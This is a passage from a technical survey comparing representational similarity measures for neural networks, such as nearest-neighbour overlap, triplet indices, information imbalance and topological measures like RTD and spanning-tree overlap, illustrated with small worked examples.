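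A chance-corrected score puts this level at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

$$\frac{\mathrm{mKNN}-c}{1-c}, \qquad c=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

The correction has little effect when $k$ is a small part of $n$. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, an April 2026 preprint, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues use the nearly identical $k/n$ as the chance level and find that subtracting it changes scores by at most about 0.009 at $n=1{,}024$. The effect is much greater when $k$ is a large part of $n$, as with X and Z at $k=5$, where the overlap of 0.4 is below chance and the corrected score is −0.6.

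A score can also be far above chance and still low. With a million inputs and $k=10$, an overlap of 1% is a thousand times the chance level, but 99% of the neighbours differ between the networks. Koepke and colleagues argue that multiples of chance are the wrong measure of whether two representations are the same, because identical representations would match at every scale.

At large $k$, the score depends on which inputs are farthest away. Let $s_i$ be the number of inputs that both networks leave out of the $k$ nearest of input $i$. The two neighbour sets together then cover the other $n-1-s_i$ inputs. Their sizes add up to $2k$, which counts every common neighbour twice, so

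$$|P_i\cap Q_i| = 2k-(n-1)+s_i$$

The first part is fixed by arithmetic, and only $s_i$ depends on the networks. For X and Z at $k=5$, the fixed part is 2. The three farthest inputs from a member of P are the cluster R in X and the cluster Q in Z, so $s_i$ is 0. It is also 0 for members of Q and R. The overlap is therefore 2/5 = 0.4, the lowest possible score at this $k$.

At $k=7$, each neighbourhood leaves out only the farthest input. X and W have an overlap of 0.90 there, but they agree on the farthest input for only three of the nine points, and the corrected score is 0.24. Substituting the counting formula into the corrected score shows that the corrected overlap of the $k$ nearest inputs always equals the corrected overlap of the $n-1-k$ farthest. Raising $k$ past the middle of the range therefore moves the test towards comparing only the most distant inputs.

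### Why no choice of k gives RSA or CKA

Neighbour overlap ignores how far away the neighbours are at every $k$, as the staircase in the first section showed. CKNNA can become CKA at $k=n-1$ because it keeps the numerical similarities. Neighbour overlap only counts shared neighbours, so at $k=n-1$, where every other point is a neighbour, it is at its maximum for any two representations.

Neighbour overlap at every $k$ does not determine Spearman RSA, even though both measures use only the order of distances and ignore their lengths. In an example adapted from Soares and colleagues, network A places four inputs at 0, 1, 10 and 12, and network B places them at 0, 1, 10 and 10.5. Every input ranks the other three in the same order in both networks, so the overlap is 1 at every $k$. But the last two inputs are farther apart than the first two in A and closer together in B, and Spearman RSA falls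 to 0.89. Neighbour overlap cannot detect this change because it only compares distances from the same input, and these two distances have no input in common.

### Why the number of inputs matters as much as k

The neighbourhood fraction $k/n$ sets how fine the comparison is. Ten neighbours are about 1% of an evaluation set of 1,024 inputs and 0.001% of a set of a million. As more inputs of the same kind are added, the tenth-nearest one lies closer, so a comparison with the same $k$ tests agreement about smaller differences.

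Koepke and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a car. In a small evaluation set, its nearest neighbour in both a vision network and a language network may be the only other car. In a large set, its nearest neighbour in the vision network may be a car photographed in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language network is a caption about the same model of car. Both are better matches than the neighbour in the small set, but the overlap between the networks is lower.

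They also measured how much closer the neighbours get. For 1,024 Wikipedia images, the average cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour in the vision network DINOv2 rose from 0.799 when they searched among 1,024 images to 0.906 among a million. For vectors of length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of about 0.63 and 0.43. For the captions in the language model OpenLLaMA, the similarity rose from 0.502 to 0.757.

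A thousandfold increase in $n$ thus shortened the distance by only about a third, as expected if the images vary in many ways at once. If inputs are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional space, the distance to the $k$th neighbour is proportional to $(k/n)^{1/d}$. Increasing the number of inputs from 1,024 to a million at fixed $k$ divides this distance by 31 in two dimensions, but by only 1.4 in twenty.

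### The crossing law

Shi and colleagues worked out which disagreements cost neighbours. They start with one input $i$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours in network A, and choose any distance $t$ in network B. Two counts then matter:

- $\mathrm{out}_i(t)$ is the number of A's neighbours that lie farther than $t$ from $i$ in B.
- $\mathrm{in}_i(t)$ is the number of inputs that are not A's neighbours but lie within $t$ of $i$ in B.

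For every $t$, the number of neighbours that $i$ loses between A and B lies between these two counts. If at least $k$ inputs lie within $t$ in B, then B's $k$ nearest all do, so every neighbour pushed beyond $t$ is lost and every replacement is an input pulled within $t$. If fewer than $k$ inputs lie within $t$ in B, the same argument works with the two counts exchanged.

In the nine-point example, take member a of cluster P with $k=1$, and let X be network A and W network B. The nearest neighbour of a in X is b. In W, b is at distance 3 from a, and c is at distance 1. For $t=2$, one input has left the neighbourhood and another has entered, so one neighbour is lost.

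The theorem then chooses the $t$ at which the expected numbers going out and coming in are equal. With $\kappa_i$ for this common value,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{neighbours lost by } i]-\kappa_i\,\Big| \le \sqrt{\kappa_i/2}$$

The expected loss of overlap at $i$ is therefore about $\kappa_i/k$, although this approximation is loose for small neighbourhoods. If $k=10$ and $\kappa_i=4$, the expected overlap could be between 0.46 and 0.74. If $k=100$ and $\kappa_i=40$, it is between 0.56 and 0.64.

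Inputs well inside or well outside the boundary hardly affect $\kappa_i$, because the second network would have to misplace them by a long way for them to cross it. $\kappa_i$ depends mainly on how many inputs lie near the boundary and how much the networks disagree about distances of that length. Enlarging the evaluation set at a fixed $k$ moves the boundary inward, so the score depends on disagreements at shorter distances. Scores at $n=1{,}024$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$ can therefore differ without contradicting each other, since they describe the same two networks at different distances.

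The crossing law replaces a much more pessimistic guarantee. Under that guarantee, an input keeps all $k$ of its nearest neighbours if the gap between its $k$th and $(k+1)$th smallest distances is more than twice the most that any of its distances differs between the two representations. The gap shrinks as inputs are added, so the guarantee covers few inputs in a large evaluation set, even when most inputs lose only one or two neighbours.

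The law also assumes less than the CKA formula in the previous section, which needed independent errors for all pairs. Here only the distances from a single input have to be independent, given that input and its distances in A. This holds for any two fixed networks if the evaluation inputs are independent samples. The distances must also vary continuously, which rules out exact ties.

Using the law to predict a score is harder, because $\kappa_i$ depends on how distances in the two networks relate near the boundary. Shi and colleagues planned a test on held-out data, with the predictions recorded in advance, but never ran it because every method they tried for estimating that relation failed a preliminary check on synthetic data. The law explains what neighbour overlap counts, but it has not yet predicted a score.

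### Three predictions for larger evaluation sets

When $k$ is fixed and $n$ grows, the outcome depends on how the second network represents inputs that the first network places ever closer together. Shi and colleagues distinguish three cases, which they conjecture from a heuristic derivation but do not prove.

| How the networks differ at short distances | Predicted overlap at fixed $k$ as $n$ grows |
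|---|---|
| Around each input, B rescales distances equally in all directions | Rises towards 1 |
| B changes distances smoothly, but stretches some directions more than others | Settles between 0 and 1 |
| B separates inputs that A places arbitrarily close together | Falls towards 0 |

The Mercator map is an example of the first case. It enlarges Greenland far more than Kenya, but it enlarges all directions equally around any one town, so the nearest villages are still the nearest.

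For the second case, imagine inputs spread evenly over a flat sheet that B stretches to twice its length in one direction. The neighbourhood in A is a circle, and the neighbourhood in B, drawn back onto the unstretched sheet, is an ellipse of the same area. The circle and ellipse share 78% of their area however small they are, so apart from sampling noise the overlap stays near 0.78 for a thousand inputs or a million.

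The car example could belong to the third case. If the vision network places two photographs close together because the poses match, and the language network keeps their captions apart because the car models differ, a denser evaluation set will contain more and more such pairs.

The derivation rests on an approximation for small losses:

$$1-\mathrm{mKNN}\ \approx\ \frac{d}{2}\,\bar\sigma(r_k), \qquad r_k\propto\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}$$

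Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary, $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$th neighbour in A, and $\bar\sigma(r)$ is the typical disagreement about inputs at distance $r$, as a fraction of $r$. As $r$ shrinks, this fraction tends to zero in the first case, tends to a constant in the second, and grows without limit in the third. If $k$ grows in proportion to $n$, then $r_k$ stays the same, and so should the score. Koepke and colleagues therefore also report scores at $k=n/100$.

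The conjecture assumes that the inputs fill a smooth space with no gaps or clumps. Real evaluation sets are finite and often made up of classes, as in the nine-point example, where the score both rises and falls as $k$ increases.

### Measures that cover every scale

The simplest way to avoid choosing one $k$ is to plot the overlap against $k$. Koepke and colleagues do this for vision and language networks, on logarithmic axes. The raw curve always ends at 1 for any two networks, so the plot should also show the chance level.

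Soares and colleagues instead compress the comparison into a single number, using questions about order. The triplet similarity index (TSI) picks an input and two others at random and asks which of the two is closer:

$$\mathrm{TSI}=\Pr\big(\text{both networks agree whether } i \text{ is closer to } j \text{ or to } l\big)$$

The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) compares two separate pairs, measuring how often the networks agree on whether $i$ is closer to $j$ than $l$ is to $m$. A TSI of 0.8 means that the networks agree on 80% of the triplets. If ties are rare, unrelated networks score about 1/2 on both indices, regardless of the number of inputs or neurons.

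Computing either index exactly takes time of order $n^2\log n$. Sampling is far cheaper. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the exact value with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

random triplets or quadruplets. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability, that is 18,445 comparisons, for a thousand inputs or a billion.

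Soares and colleagues proved that, without ties, TSI equals 1 exactly when neighbour overlap equals 1 at every $k$ from 1 to $n-2$. For imperfect agreement they proved an upper bound, with $\mathrm{mKNN}_k$ for the overlap at $k$:

$$\mathrm{TSI}\ \le\ \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{2}}\sum_{k=1}^{n-2}k\cdot\mathrm{mKNN}_k$$

TSI captures the consistency of neighbourhoods at all scales, as they infer from the link, but very unevenly, because the weight of each overlap in the bound is proportional to $k$. With 1,024 inputs, the overlaps from $k=1$ to $k=10$ together have about 0.0001 of the total weight. If a second network swaps every input's ten nearest neighbours with its next ten, the overlap is 0 at every $k$ up to 10, but only 100 of each input's 522,753 comparisons change, and TSI is 0.9998. Sampling makes this worse, because on average fewer than two of the 18,445 random triplets would compare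 two of an input's ten nearest neighbours with each other.

The nine points confirm that TSI belongs with RSA and CKA. TSI is 0.89 for X and W and 0.61 for X and Z, so all three measures give W as the closer match to X.

QSI is even closer to RSA. If RSA uses Kendall's rank correlation, which counts how many pairs of distances have the same order in both networks, rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives a weighted average of TSI and QSI (again assuming no ties). TSI has a weight of $4/(n+1)$ and QSI has the rest, so QSI's weight is 99.6% for 1,024 inputs. In the four-point example, TSI is 1 and QSI is 1/3.

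Information imbalance takes the opposite approach and starts from the nearest neighbour alone. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, take each input's nearest neighbour in A, look up its rank among that input's neighbours in B, and average the ranks:

$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{n}\,\big\langle\, \text{rank in } B \ \big|\ \text{rank in } A = 1\,\big\rangle$$

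Information imbalance is close to 0 if A's nearest neighbours are also near in B, and about 1 if their ranks in B are random. For X and Z it is 0.22 in both directions, the lowest value possible with nine inputs. For X and W it is 0.44, because every nearest neighbour drops to second place. Overlap at $k=1$ is then 0, whereas information imbalance reflects how far the neighbours moved. With 1,024 inputs, information imbalance would be only 0.004 if every nearest neighbour dropped to second place, so a low value doesn't guarantee that the networks share any nearest neighbours.

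The two directions can differ, which a symmetric score like neighbour overlap cannot show. Glielmo and colleagues give the example of points scattered around a curve, where the height determines the horizontal position but not the reverse. For one of the points, the nearest neighbour by height is seventh-nearest horizontally, while the nearest neighbour horizontally is 35th-nearest by height. Similarly, if A records both the shape and the colour of objects and B records only the shape, A's nearest neighbours will tend to be close in B, but B's nearest neighbours may be far apart in A because their colours differ. The software package *DADApy* (2022) includes both information imbalance and neighbourhood overlap.

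### What a reported overlap needs with it

An overlap of 0.3 is hard to interpret without both $k$ and $n$, which together set the chance level and the neighbourhood fraction. If the queries are a fixed sample and the neighbours come from a larger set, as in the searches by Koepke and colleagues, $n$ should be the size of that larger set.

Matching the neighbourhood fraction $k/n$ makes two scores comparable only if the inputs come from the same source at similar density. With 1,000 photographs and $k=10$, the fraction is 1% however the photographs are divided into classes. If there are 20 classes of 50, all ten neighbours can belong to the query's own class, and the score then depends on distinctions within classes. If there are 200 classes of five, at least six of the ten neighbours must come from other classes.

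Near-duplicates can raise the score without any wider agreement. If every photograph appears twice with slightly different cropping, almost any two competent vision networks will have an overlap near 1 at $k=1$, because each photograph's nearest neighbour in both networks will be its copy. Koepke and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their larger evaluation sets for this reason.

Neighbour overlap also depends on the rule for finding neighbours. In a test by Soares and colleagues, moving 2% of the inputs far enough reduced the overlap to close to zero, although the other 98% were unchanged. They attribute this to finding neighbours by inner product, which can make a single very long vector a neighbour of much of the evaluation set. Euclidean distance avoids the problem, as the single outlier in the previous section showed.

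## Theory: what topological measures compare

Topological measures start from the same distances as RSA, but they track how the inputs join into groups and rings as more distant pairs are linked. They do not require choosing a number of neighbours, because they go through every distance in turn. Their advocates expect them to reveal structure that distance correlations and neighbour lists miss.

### Persistent homology

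Persistent homology records at which distances structure appears and vanishes. It starts with a threshold of zero and every input on its own. As the threshold rises, two inputs become linked once their distance no longer exceeds it, and whenever three inputs all have links to one another, the triangle between them fills in. (Larger groups fill in the same way. Topologists call the growing structure a Vietoris–Rips filtration.)

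In network X from the nine-point example, clusters P, Q and R start at 0, 20 and 60, and each has members a, b and c at offsets 0, 1 and 3. At threshold 1, a joins b in every cluster. At threshold 2, c joins them. P and Q merge at 17, the gap between 3 and 20, and R joins at 37. After these eight merges, all nine inputs form one group. The other 28 of the 36 distances cause no merges, because their two inputs are already in the same group when the threshold reaches them.

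These eight links also form the minimum spanning tree. Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way to build that tree, goes through the pairs from shortest to longest and keeps a pair only if it connects two groups that are still separate, which is the definition of a merge. The merges and the tree's links are therefore the same pairs, as You and colleagues prove for any set of inputs with a fixed rule for breaking ties. For X, the links have lengths 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 17 and 37, which total 63.

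A link inside an existing group can create a loop. Suppose six photographs show an object on a turntable, which turns 60 degrees between shots, and a network places them at the corners of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1. At threshold 1, all six sides appear. Five of them merge the photographs into one group, and the sixth completes a ring around an empty middle. The loop lasts until the threshold reaches 1.73, the distance between corners two steps apart, when triangles fill the middle. In X, the link between a and c at threshold 3 also completes a ring, but the triangle abc fills it at once, so no loop remains.

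Each group or loop gets a bar, which runs from the threshold where it appears to the threshold where it vanishes. The list of bars is called the barcode. The hexagon's barcode has five bars from 0 to 1 for the groups that merge into others, one endless bar for the group that remains, and one bar from 1 to 1.73 for the loop. Cavities, such as the inside of a hollow sphere, get bars too.

### Why the pairing of inputs matters

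A barcode does not record which input occupies which position. Network W swaps b and c in every cluster of X, and network Z swaps the clusters Q and R, but the inputs occupy the same nine positions in all three networks. Their barcodes are therefore identical, and so is any score computed from the finished barcodes.

Some topological methods work this way. They can compare sets of points that have no correspondence, but as Wang and Hu (2026) point out in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, they discard useful information when both networks have processed the same inputs.

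The trees do differ once their links carry labels:

| | Links inside each cluster | Links between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | a–b, b–c | Pc–Qa, Qc–Ra |
| **W** | a–c, b–c | Pb–Qa, Qb–Ra |
| **Z** | a–b, b–c | Pc–Ra, Rc–Qa |

X and W share only the b–c link in each cluster, which is 3 of 8 links. X and Z share every link inside the clusters, which is 6 of 8.

### Representation topology divergence

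Barannikov and colleagues introduced representation topology divergence (RTD) in 2021. It keeps the pairing by combining the two networks' distances before computing any bars. The procedure below is based on the accounts by Klabunde and colleagues and by Wang and Hu.

1. Compute the distance matrix of each network and divide it by the 90th percentile of its entries. Call the results $w$ and $\tilde w$.
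2. Take the smaller of the two values for every pair, $m_{ij}=\min(w_{ij},\tilde w_{ij})$. The combined graph links two inputs as soon as either network places them within the threshold.
3. Compare the graph of $w$ with the combined graph at every threshold. The combined graph contains all the links of $w$ and possibly more. A bar starts when the extra links merge two groups that are still separate in $w$, and it ends when $w$ merges them too. Other bars record loops in the combined graph that have no counterpart in $w$. Together these bars form the cross-barcode.
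4. Add up the lengths of the bars.
5. Repeat this on random subsets of the evaluation set, by default 10 subsets of 500 inputs, and average the results.
6. Exchange the roles of $w$ and $\tilde w$, and average the two directions.

In practice, step 3 runs ordinary persistent homology on one larger distance matrix that contains every input twice, once with the distances of $w$ and once with those of $m$. The two copies of each input are at distance 0 from each other. An extra point at distance 0 from every input in the first copy fills in the topological features of the graph of $w$, so bars appear only where the graphs of $w$ and $m$ differ.

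RTD is computed on subsets of the inputs because finding loops requires keeping track of triangles, and 500 inputs become 1,001 points in the larger matrix, with about 167 million possible triangles. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) lists uses of RTD that include tracking how a network's layers approach their final state during training and detecting shifted images.

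Klabunde and colleagues write that an RTD of zero indicates equivalent representations. What it implies is weaker. Suppose a second network places the six turntable photographs on a straight line, 1 apart. No distance in the hexagon is longer than the matching distance on the line, so the combined graph is simply the graph of the hexagon. Starting from the hexagon, RTD is therefore 0, although the two arrangements are very different. Starting from the line, the loop leaves a bar of length 0.73. (Both values leave out the division by the percentile, and the second counts only merges and loops.)

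Distances between inputs can differ between two networks even when RTD is zero in both directions. For example, one network may place three inputs on a line at 0, 1 and 2, while another bends that line into a right angle at the middle input. The distance between the end inputs is 2 in the first network and 1.41 in the second. In both, the inputs merge at threshold 1, and the third link appears together with the triangle that fills the loop. Without rescaling, RTD is 0 in both directions. This result implies that each network's clusters, loops and cavities match those of the combined graph at every threshold, in the same places, but distances that affect none of these features can still differ.

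### RTD-Lite and the weight of long links

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, drop the loops and keep only the merges. Since the merges are the links of a minimum spanning tree, the calculation becomes a subtraction:

$$\mathrm{RTDL}(w,\tilde w)=L(w)-L\big(\min(w,\tilde w)\big)$$

where $L$ is the total length of the minimum spanning tree. The combined graph never has a longer tree than $w$, because none of its distances is longer. The difference is how much earlier the inputs merge once the other network's links are available, added up over all $n-1$ merges.

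This takes time and memory of order $n^2$, the same order as the distance matrix. Computing the separate bars as well takes slightly longer, by a factor that hardly grows with $n$.

For X and W, the combined graph places a at distance 1 from both b and c. Each cluster's tree shrinks from $1+2$ to $1+1$, while the gaps of 17 and 37 between the clusters stay the same. The total length falls from 63 to 60, so the one-sided value is 3, from three bars from 1 to 2. For X and Z, nothing changes inside the clusters. But P lies 17 from Q in X and 17 from R in Z, so the combined graph's tree connects P to both clusters with links of length 17, which replaces the link of length 37. The tree has length 43, so the value is 20, from a single bar from 17 to 37.

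The 90th percentile is 60 in all three networks, which gives 0.05 for W and 0.33 for Z. A lower value means more similar, so RTD-Lite, like RSA and CKA, ranks W as the closer match to X. This is because RTD-Lite uses the tree to select links but then adds up distances, which are the lengths of its bars. Every input in W has a new nearest neighbour, yet each rearranged cluster adds only 1 to the sum, whereas one displaced cluster in Z adds 20.

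Dividing by a percentile can itself create differences. The hexagon and the line have trees with the same five links, all of length 1, so RTD-Lite is 0 in both directions before the division. But the 90th percentile is 2 for the hexagon and 4 for the line. After the division, the links have length 0.5 in one network and 0.25 in the other, and RTD-Lite is 1.25 in one direction and 0 in the other. The average, 0.63, is nearly twice the value for X and Z, although the trees have not changed. It comes from how long the tree's links are compared with the longest distances, which is a real difference between the networks but hardly one of cluster structure.

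### A symmetric divergence and a score based on ranks

Wang and Hu aim to fix two problems with RTD. Its two directions can give very different values, and the values have no fixed range and grow with the number of inputs.

Both directions of RTD-Lite subtract the same tree length, $L(\min(w,\tilde w))$, so they differ by $L(w)-L(\tilde w)$. Each of these two lengths depends on only one network. Shuffling the pairing of the inputs would therefore leave the difference unchanged, so it gives no information about how well the networks agree.

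Their symmetric version, SRTD, compares the combined graph with the graph of entrywise maxima, which links two inputs only when both networks place them within the threshold. Exchanging the networks changes neither graph, so one calculation replaces two. The lite form is again a subtraction:

$$\mathrm{SRTD\text{-}lite}(w,\tilde w)=L\big(\max(w,\tilde w)\big)-L\big(\min(w,\tilde w)\big)$$

This is $73-60=13$ for X and W, and $106-43=63$ for X and Z. Dividing by 60 gives 0.22 and 1.05. The conclusion is the same as with RTD-Lite.

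Wang and Hu prove that SRTD-lite is the sum of RTD-Lite and a counterpart built from the maxima, which here gives $13=3+10$ and $63=20+43$. Half of SRTD-lite therefore lies between those two quantities, as 6.5 lies between 3 and 10. Wang and Hu state this for SRTD-lite itself, but their proof supports it only for the half, and the sum of two positive numbers is larger than either of them.

SRTD still adds up distances, so a few very long bars can make up most of the total, as the single bar of length 20 did for Z. For comparisons across layers, models and data sets, Wang and Hu therefore propose a second measure, normalised topological similarity (NTS). It takes every pair of inputs linked in at least one of the two trees, which they call the core pairs, and computes the Spearman correlation of a value for each pair across the two networks. There are two versions:

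- **NTS-E** uses the distance between the two inputs.
- **NTS-M** uses the threshold at which the two inputs first belong to the same group. This equals the longest link on the path between them in the tree.

X and W have 13 core pairs, with an NTS-E of 0.38 and an NTS-M of 0.62. X and Z have 10 core pairs, with scores of 0.87 and 0.95, so Z is now the closer match to X. Using ranks removes the advantage of long links, and the core pairs are mainly near neighbours because most links in any tree are short.

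NTS-E is stricter than NTS-M because it also depends on which points link two groups when they merge. Suppose inputs a, b and c lie at 0, 1 and 3 in one network, and at 1, 0 and 3 in the other. In both networks, a and b merge at threshold 1 and c joins them at threshold 2, so NTS-M is 1. But c joins through b in the first network and through a in the second, and NTS-E is 0.5. Wang and Hu prove that an NTS-E of 1 implies an NTS-M of 1 and claim that the reverse can fail. The three inputs above show that the claim is right, but Wang and Hu's own four-input example does not, because its merges happen in a different order in the two networks.

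NTS ranges from −1 to 1, but unrelated networks tend to score below 0 on NTS-E. When the pairing of inputs between two networks is shuffled, the core pairs from either network's tree are close together in that network but usually far apart in the other. This choice of pairs produces a negative correlation by itself. If the links of both trees are shorter than nearly all other distances, the expected NTS-E in a large evaluation set is about −0.75. Measuring how far a score lies above chance therefore requires shuffling the inputs, finding the core pairs again and recomputing the score.

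SRTD-lite and NTS-E both take time of order $n^2$ times the number of neurons, mostly to compute the distances. NTS-E needs neither division by a percentile nor a combined matrix, so it uses less memory. However, it depends on ranks, which change in jumps, so a network cannot be trained to raise it by following gradients. RTD-Lite and SRTD-lite can be used in a training objective. Full SRTD, like RTD, has to keep track of triangles and still requires a lot of computation.

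### Counting shared links

The spanning-tree overlap from the first section ignores lengths altogether. You and colleagues call it $H_0$ skeleton overlap, after the topologists' symbol for connected groups:

$$S_{\mathrm{tree}}=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

$T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the sets of links in the two networks' trees. The overlap is 0.38 between X and W, and 0.75 between X and Z.

| Measure | X and W (neighbours differ) | X and Z (clusters swapped) | Closer match to X |
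|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Lite (lower is closer) | 0.05 | 0.33 | W |
| SRTD-lite (lower is closer) | 0.22 | 1.05 | W |
| NTS-E | 0.38 | 0.87 | Z |
| NTS-M | 0.62 | 0.95 | Z |
| Spanning-tree overlap | 0.38 | 0.75 | Z |

Topological measures therefore give conflicting results for these networks in the same way as neighbour overlap and CKA do. All five topological measures start from minimum spanning trees. Whether a measure's results match those of CKA or neighbour overlap depends on whether it treats the lengths of the trees' links as distances.

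Shuffling the pairing gives the chance level of the overlap. A tree has $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible links, so a given link in one tree is also in a shuffled tree with probability $2/n$. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.002, about twice that of neighbour overlap at $k=1$.

The tree overlap has no $k$, but it still has the scale problem described in the previous section, because most of the tree's links become shorter in a denser evaluation set. Tree overlaps from evaluation sets of different sizes are therefore no more comparable than neighbour overlaps at $k=1$ from such sets.

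The overlap in links between clusters also doesn't distinguish W, which keeps the three clusters in place, from Z, which exchanges two of them. Neither network shares such a link with X. P connects to Q through its member c in X but through b in W, because b and c have swapped positions. The overlap counts this as a complete disagreement, just as it does when P connects to a different cluster. NTS-M handles this case better, because any member of P first joins any member of Q at threshold 17 in both X and W.

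### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte's topological RSA takes another route and never builds a tree. It picks a lower threshold $l$ and an upper threshold $u$, transforms every distance, and then correlates the two matrices as in ordinary RSA:

$$g(d)=\begin{cases}0 & d\le l\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-l}{u-l} & l<d<u\\[4pt] 1 & d\ge u\end{cases}$$

All distances below $l$ count as equally close, and all distances above $u$ count as equally far. This is because very small differences may be noise, and the exact distance between two unrelated inputs may not matter, which resembles Huh and colleagues' reason for giving up CKA. If $l$ and $u$ are almost equal, all that remains is a table of which inputs are close. If all the distances lie between $l$ and $u$, topological RSA with Pearson correlation is ordinary RSA.

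The thresholds choose the scale, much as $k$ does for neighbour overlap:

| Thresholds $l$ and $u$ | X and W | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.09 | 1 |
| 3 and 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 23 and 37 | 1 | 0 |

With thresholds of 1 and 2, only the closest pair in each cluster counts as close, and W has a different closest pair. With thresholds between 3 and 17, the transformed matrix records only which inputs belong to the same cluster, and the clusters are the same in all three networks. With thresholds of 23 and 37, P counts as close to Q in X and W but close to R in Z.

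Topological RSA compares one pair of inputs at a time, like ordinary RSA, and does not identify groups or loops despite its name. The effect of a threshold set as a distance depends on each network's scale, so one would normally set thresholds as percentiles of the network's own distances. With percentile thresholds, an input in a sparse region may have no close neighbours, whereas neighbour overlap gives every input exactly $k$.

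### Which kinds of agreement imply which

If topology captures something the other measures miss, there should be pairs of networks that agree on everything else and differ in topology. Shi and colleagues work out when this can happen. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets the stronger one also meets the weaker one. For exact agreement, and with no two distances equal, their Proposition 1 gives these implications:

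| Exact agreement on ... | implies exact agreement on ... |
|---|---|
| all distances, up to a common factor | the order of all distances |
| the order of all distances | each input's ranking of the others, and the sequence of merges with the link that causes each one |
| each input's ranking of the others | the neighbour sets at every $k$ |
| the sequence of merges and their links | the spanning tree, and each input's nearest neighbour |

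A linear CKA of exactly 1 belongs in the top row because it requires the two networks' squared distances to be proportional. Below the criterion based on the order of all distances, the criteria split into two branches, one for neighbour sets and one for trees, and neither branch implies the other.

Four inputs are enough to show that neighbour sets do not determine the tree. Inputs p and r are the ends of the lower side of a trapezium, and q and s are the corresponding ends of the upper side, directly or nearly above them at a height of 1. In network A the lower side has length 3 and the upper side 3.1. In network B these lengths are swapped. Every input ranks the other three in the same order in both networks, so neighbour overlap is 1 at every $k$. But the tree includes one long link between the left pair and the right pair, and this is the shorter of the two sides, which is p–r in A and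 q–s in B. The trees therefore share only 2 of 3 links. As in the four-point example of the previous section, neighbour rankings do not determine which of two distances is shorter when the distances have no input in common.

No distance in this example changes by more than 0.1, so the missing link is weak evidence about the global arrangement. The merge lengths hardly change either. If no distance changes by more than some amount $\varepsilon$, every link appears at most $\varepsilon$ earlier or later, and each merge length in the sorted list changes by at most $\varepsilon$. However, small errors can still change which links are in the tree by reversing the order of two nearly equal distances, so tree overlap can fall for the same reason as neighbour overlap.

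The opposite case occurs when four inputs lie on a line with gaps of 1, 2 and 4 in one network and 4, 2 and 1 in the other. The tree links each input to the next in both networks, so tree overlap is 1. But the second input's nearest neighbour changes from the first input to the third, and the third input's changes from the second to the fourth, so neighbour overlap at $k=1$ is 0.5.

The two branches are less independent in practice than these examples suggest, because every spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. An input stays isolated until the threshold reaches the distance to its nearest neighbour, so the link that appears then must be a merge.

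Shi and colleagues' Proposition 2 gives the share of the tree that these links make up. If $M$ pairs of inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, the $n$ nearest-neighbour relations give $n-M$ different links, since each mutual pair supplies the same link twice. The tree has $n-1$ links, so the other $M-1$, called bridges, connect the resulting groups. No input can belong to two mutual pairs, so $M$ is at most $n/2$, and the nearest-neighbour links make up at least half the tree.

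In X, a and b are mutual nearest neighbours in each cluster, so $M=3$. Six of the eight links join a point to its nearest neighbour, and the other two are bridges.

It follows that tree overlap can never be much lower than half the neighbour overlap at $k=1$. If $s_1$ is that neighbour overlap and $M$ is the number of mutual pairs in one of the networks, then

$$S_{\mathrm{tree}}\ \ge\ \frac{\max\{\,n s_1-M,\ n s_1/2\,\}}{n-1}$$

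because $n s_1$ inputs keep their nearest neighbour, both trees contain the links to those neighbours, and at most $M$ of the links are counted twice. For X and Z, $s_1$ is 1 and the bound is $(9-3)/8=0.75$, exactly the observed overlap. All of the agreement between these two trees comes from nearest neighbours, and none from the bridges.

This weakens the case for calling tree overlap a global counterpart of neighbour overlap, because a high overlap can come almost entirely from the tree's shortest links. In the vision and language models that Shi and colleagues examined, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. Counting shared bridges separately would better test agreement beyond the nearest neighbour, although even this count can miss clusters that stay in place, as the bridges in W show.

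The implications in the table hold only for exact agreement. A CKA of 1 guarantees identical neighbours and identical trees, but X and W have a CKA of 0.996 while sharing no nearest neighbours and only 3 of 8 tree links. The ordering explains which differences can leave a score unchanged, but because trained networks never agree exactly, a high score on one measure does not imply a high score on another.

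### What loops add

A tree contains no loops, so none of the tree measures distinguishes a ring from a line. With the turntable photographs, the hexagon and the line share all five tree links at the same lengths, and RTD-Lite and SRTD-lite are 0 before rescaling. All six sides of the hexagon are equally long, so tree overlap is 1 if the tie-breaking rule leaves out the side between the first and last photographs. Full RTD detects the loop, but it has to track triangles.

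With 1,000 photographs around the turntable, neighbour overlap at $k=2$ is 0.999, because only the two photographs at the ends of the line lose a neighbour. In this case, neighbour overlap at small $k$ and the tree both miss the loop. RSA and CKA detect it, with Pearson RSA between the ring and the line at about 0.63 and linear CKA at about 0.43, because photographs from opposite ends of the line are next to each other on the ring.

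Some distance-based score could also detect any difference in loops, because the order of all distances determines the order in which links and triangles appear, and therefore which loops open and close. A monotone distortion can lengthen or shorten a loop's bar but cannot create or remove one. The barcode adds a description of the change. A CKA of 0.43 could come from a broken ring, a few outliers or clusters that moved, and the loop bar narrows this down to a ring that exists in one network but not the other. This matters most for inputs expected to form a cycle, such as viewing angles, hues or times of day.

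## Tests with a known answer: constructed data and model benchmarks

An example with a handful of points can show that two measures give conflicting results, but not which one to trust on real networks. To judge that, researchers test the measures on cases where they already know the answer. Some construct a set of points and change it step by step, so that each step should lower the similarity score. Others train networks in groups and check whether a measure gives higher similarity scores to networks from the same group.

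### Rings and clusters

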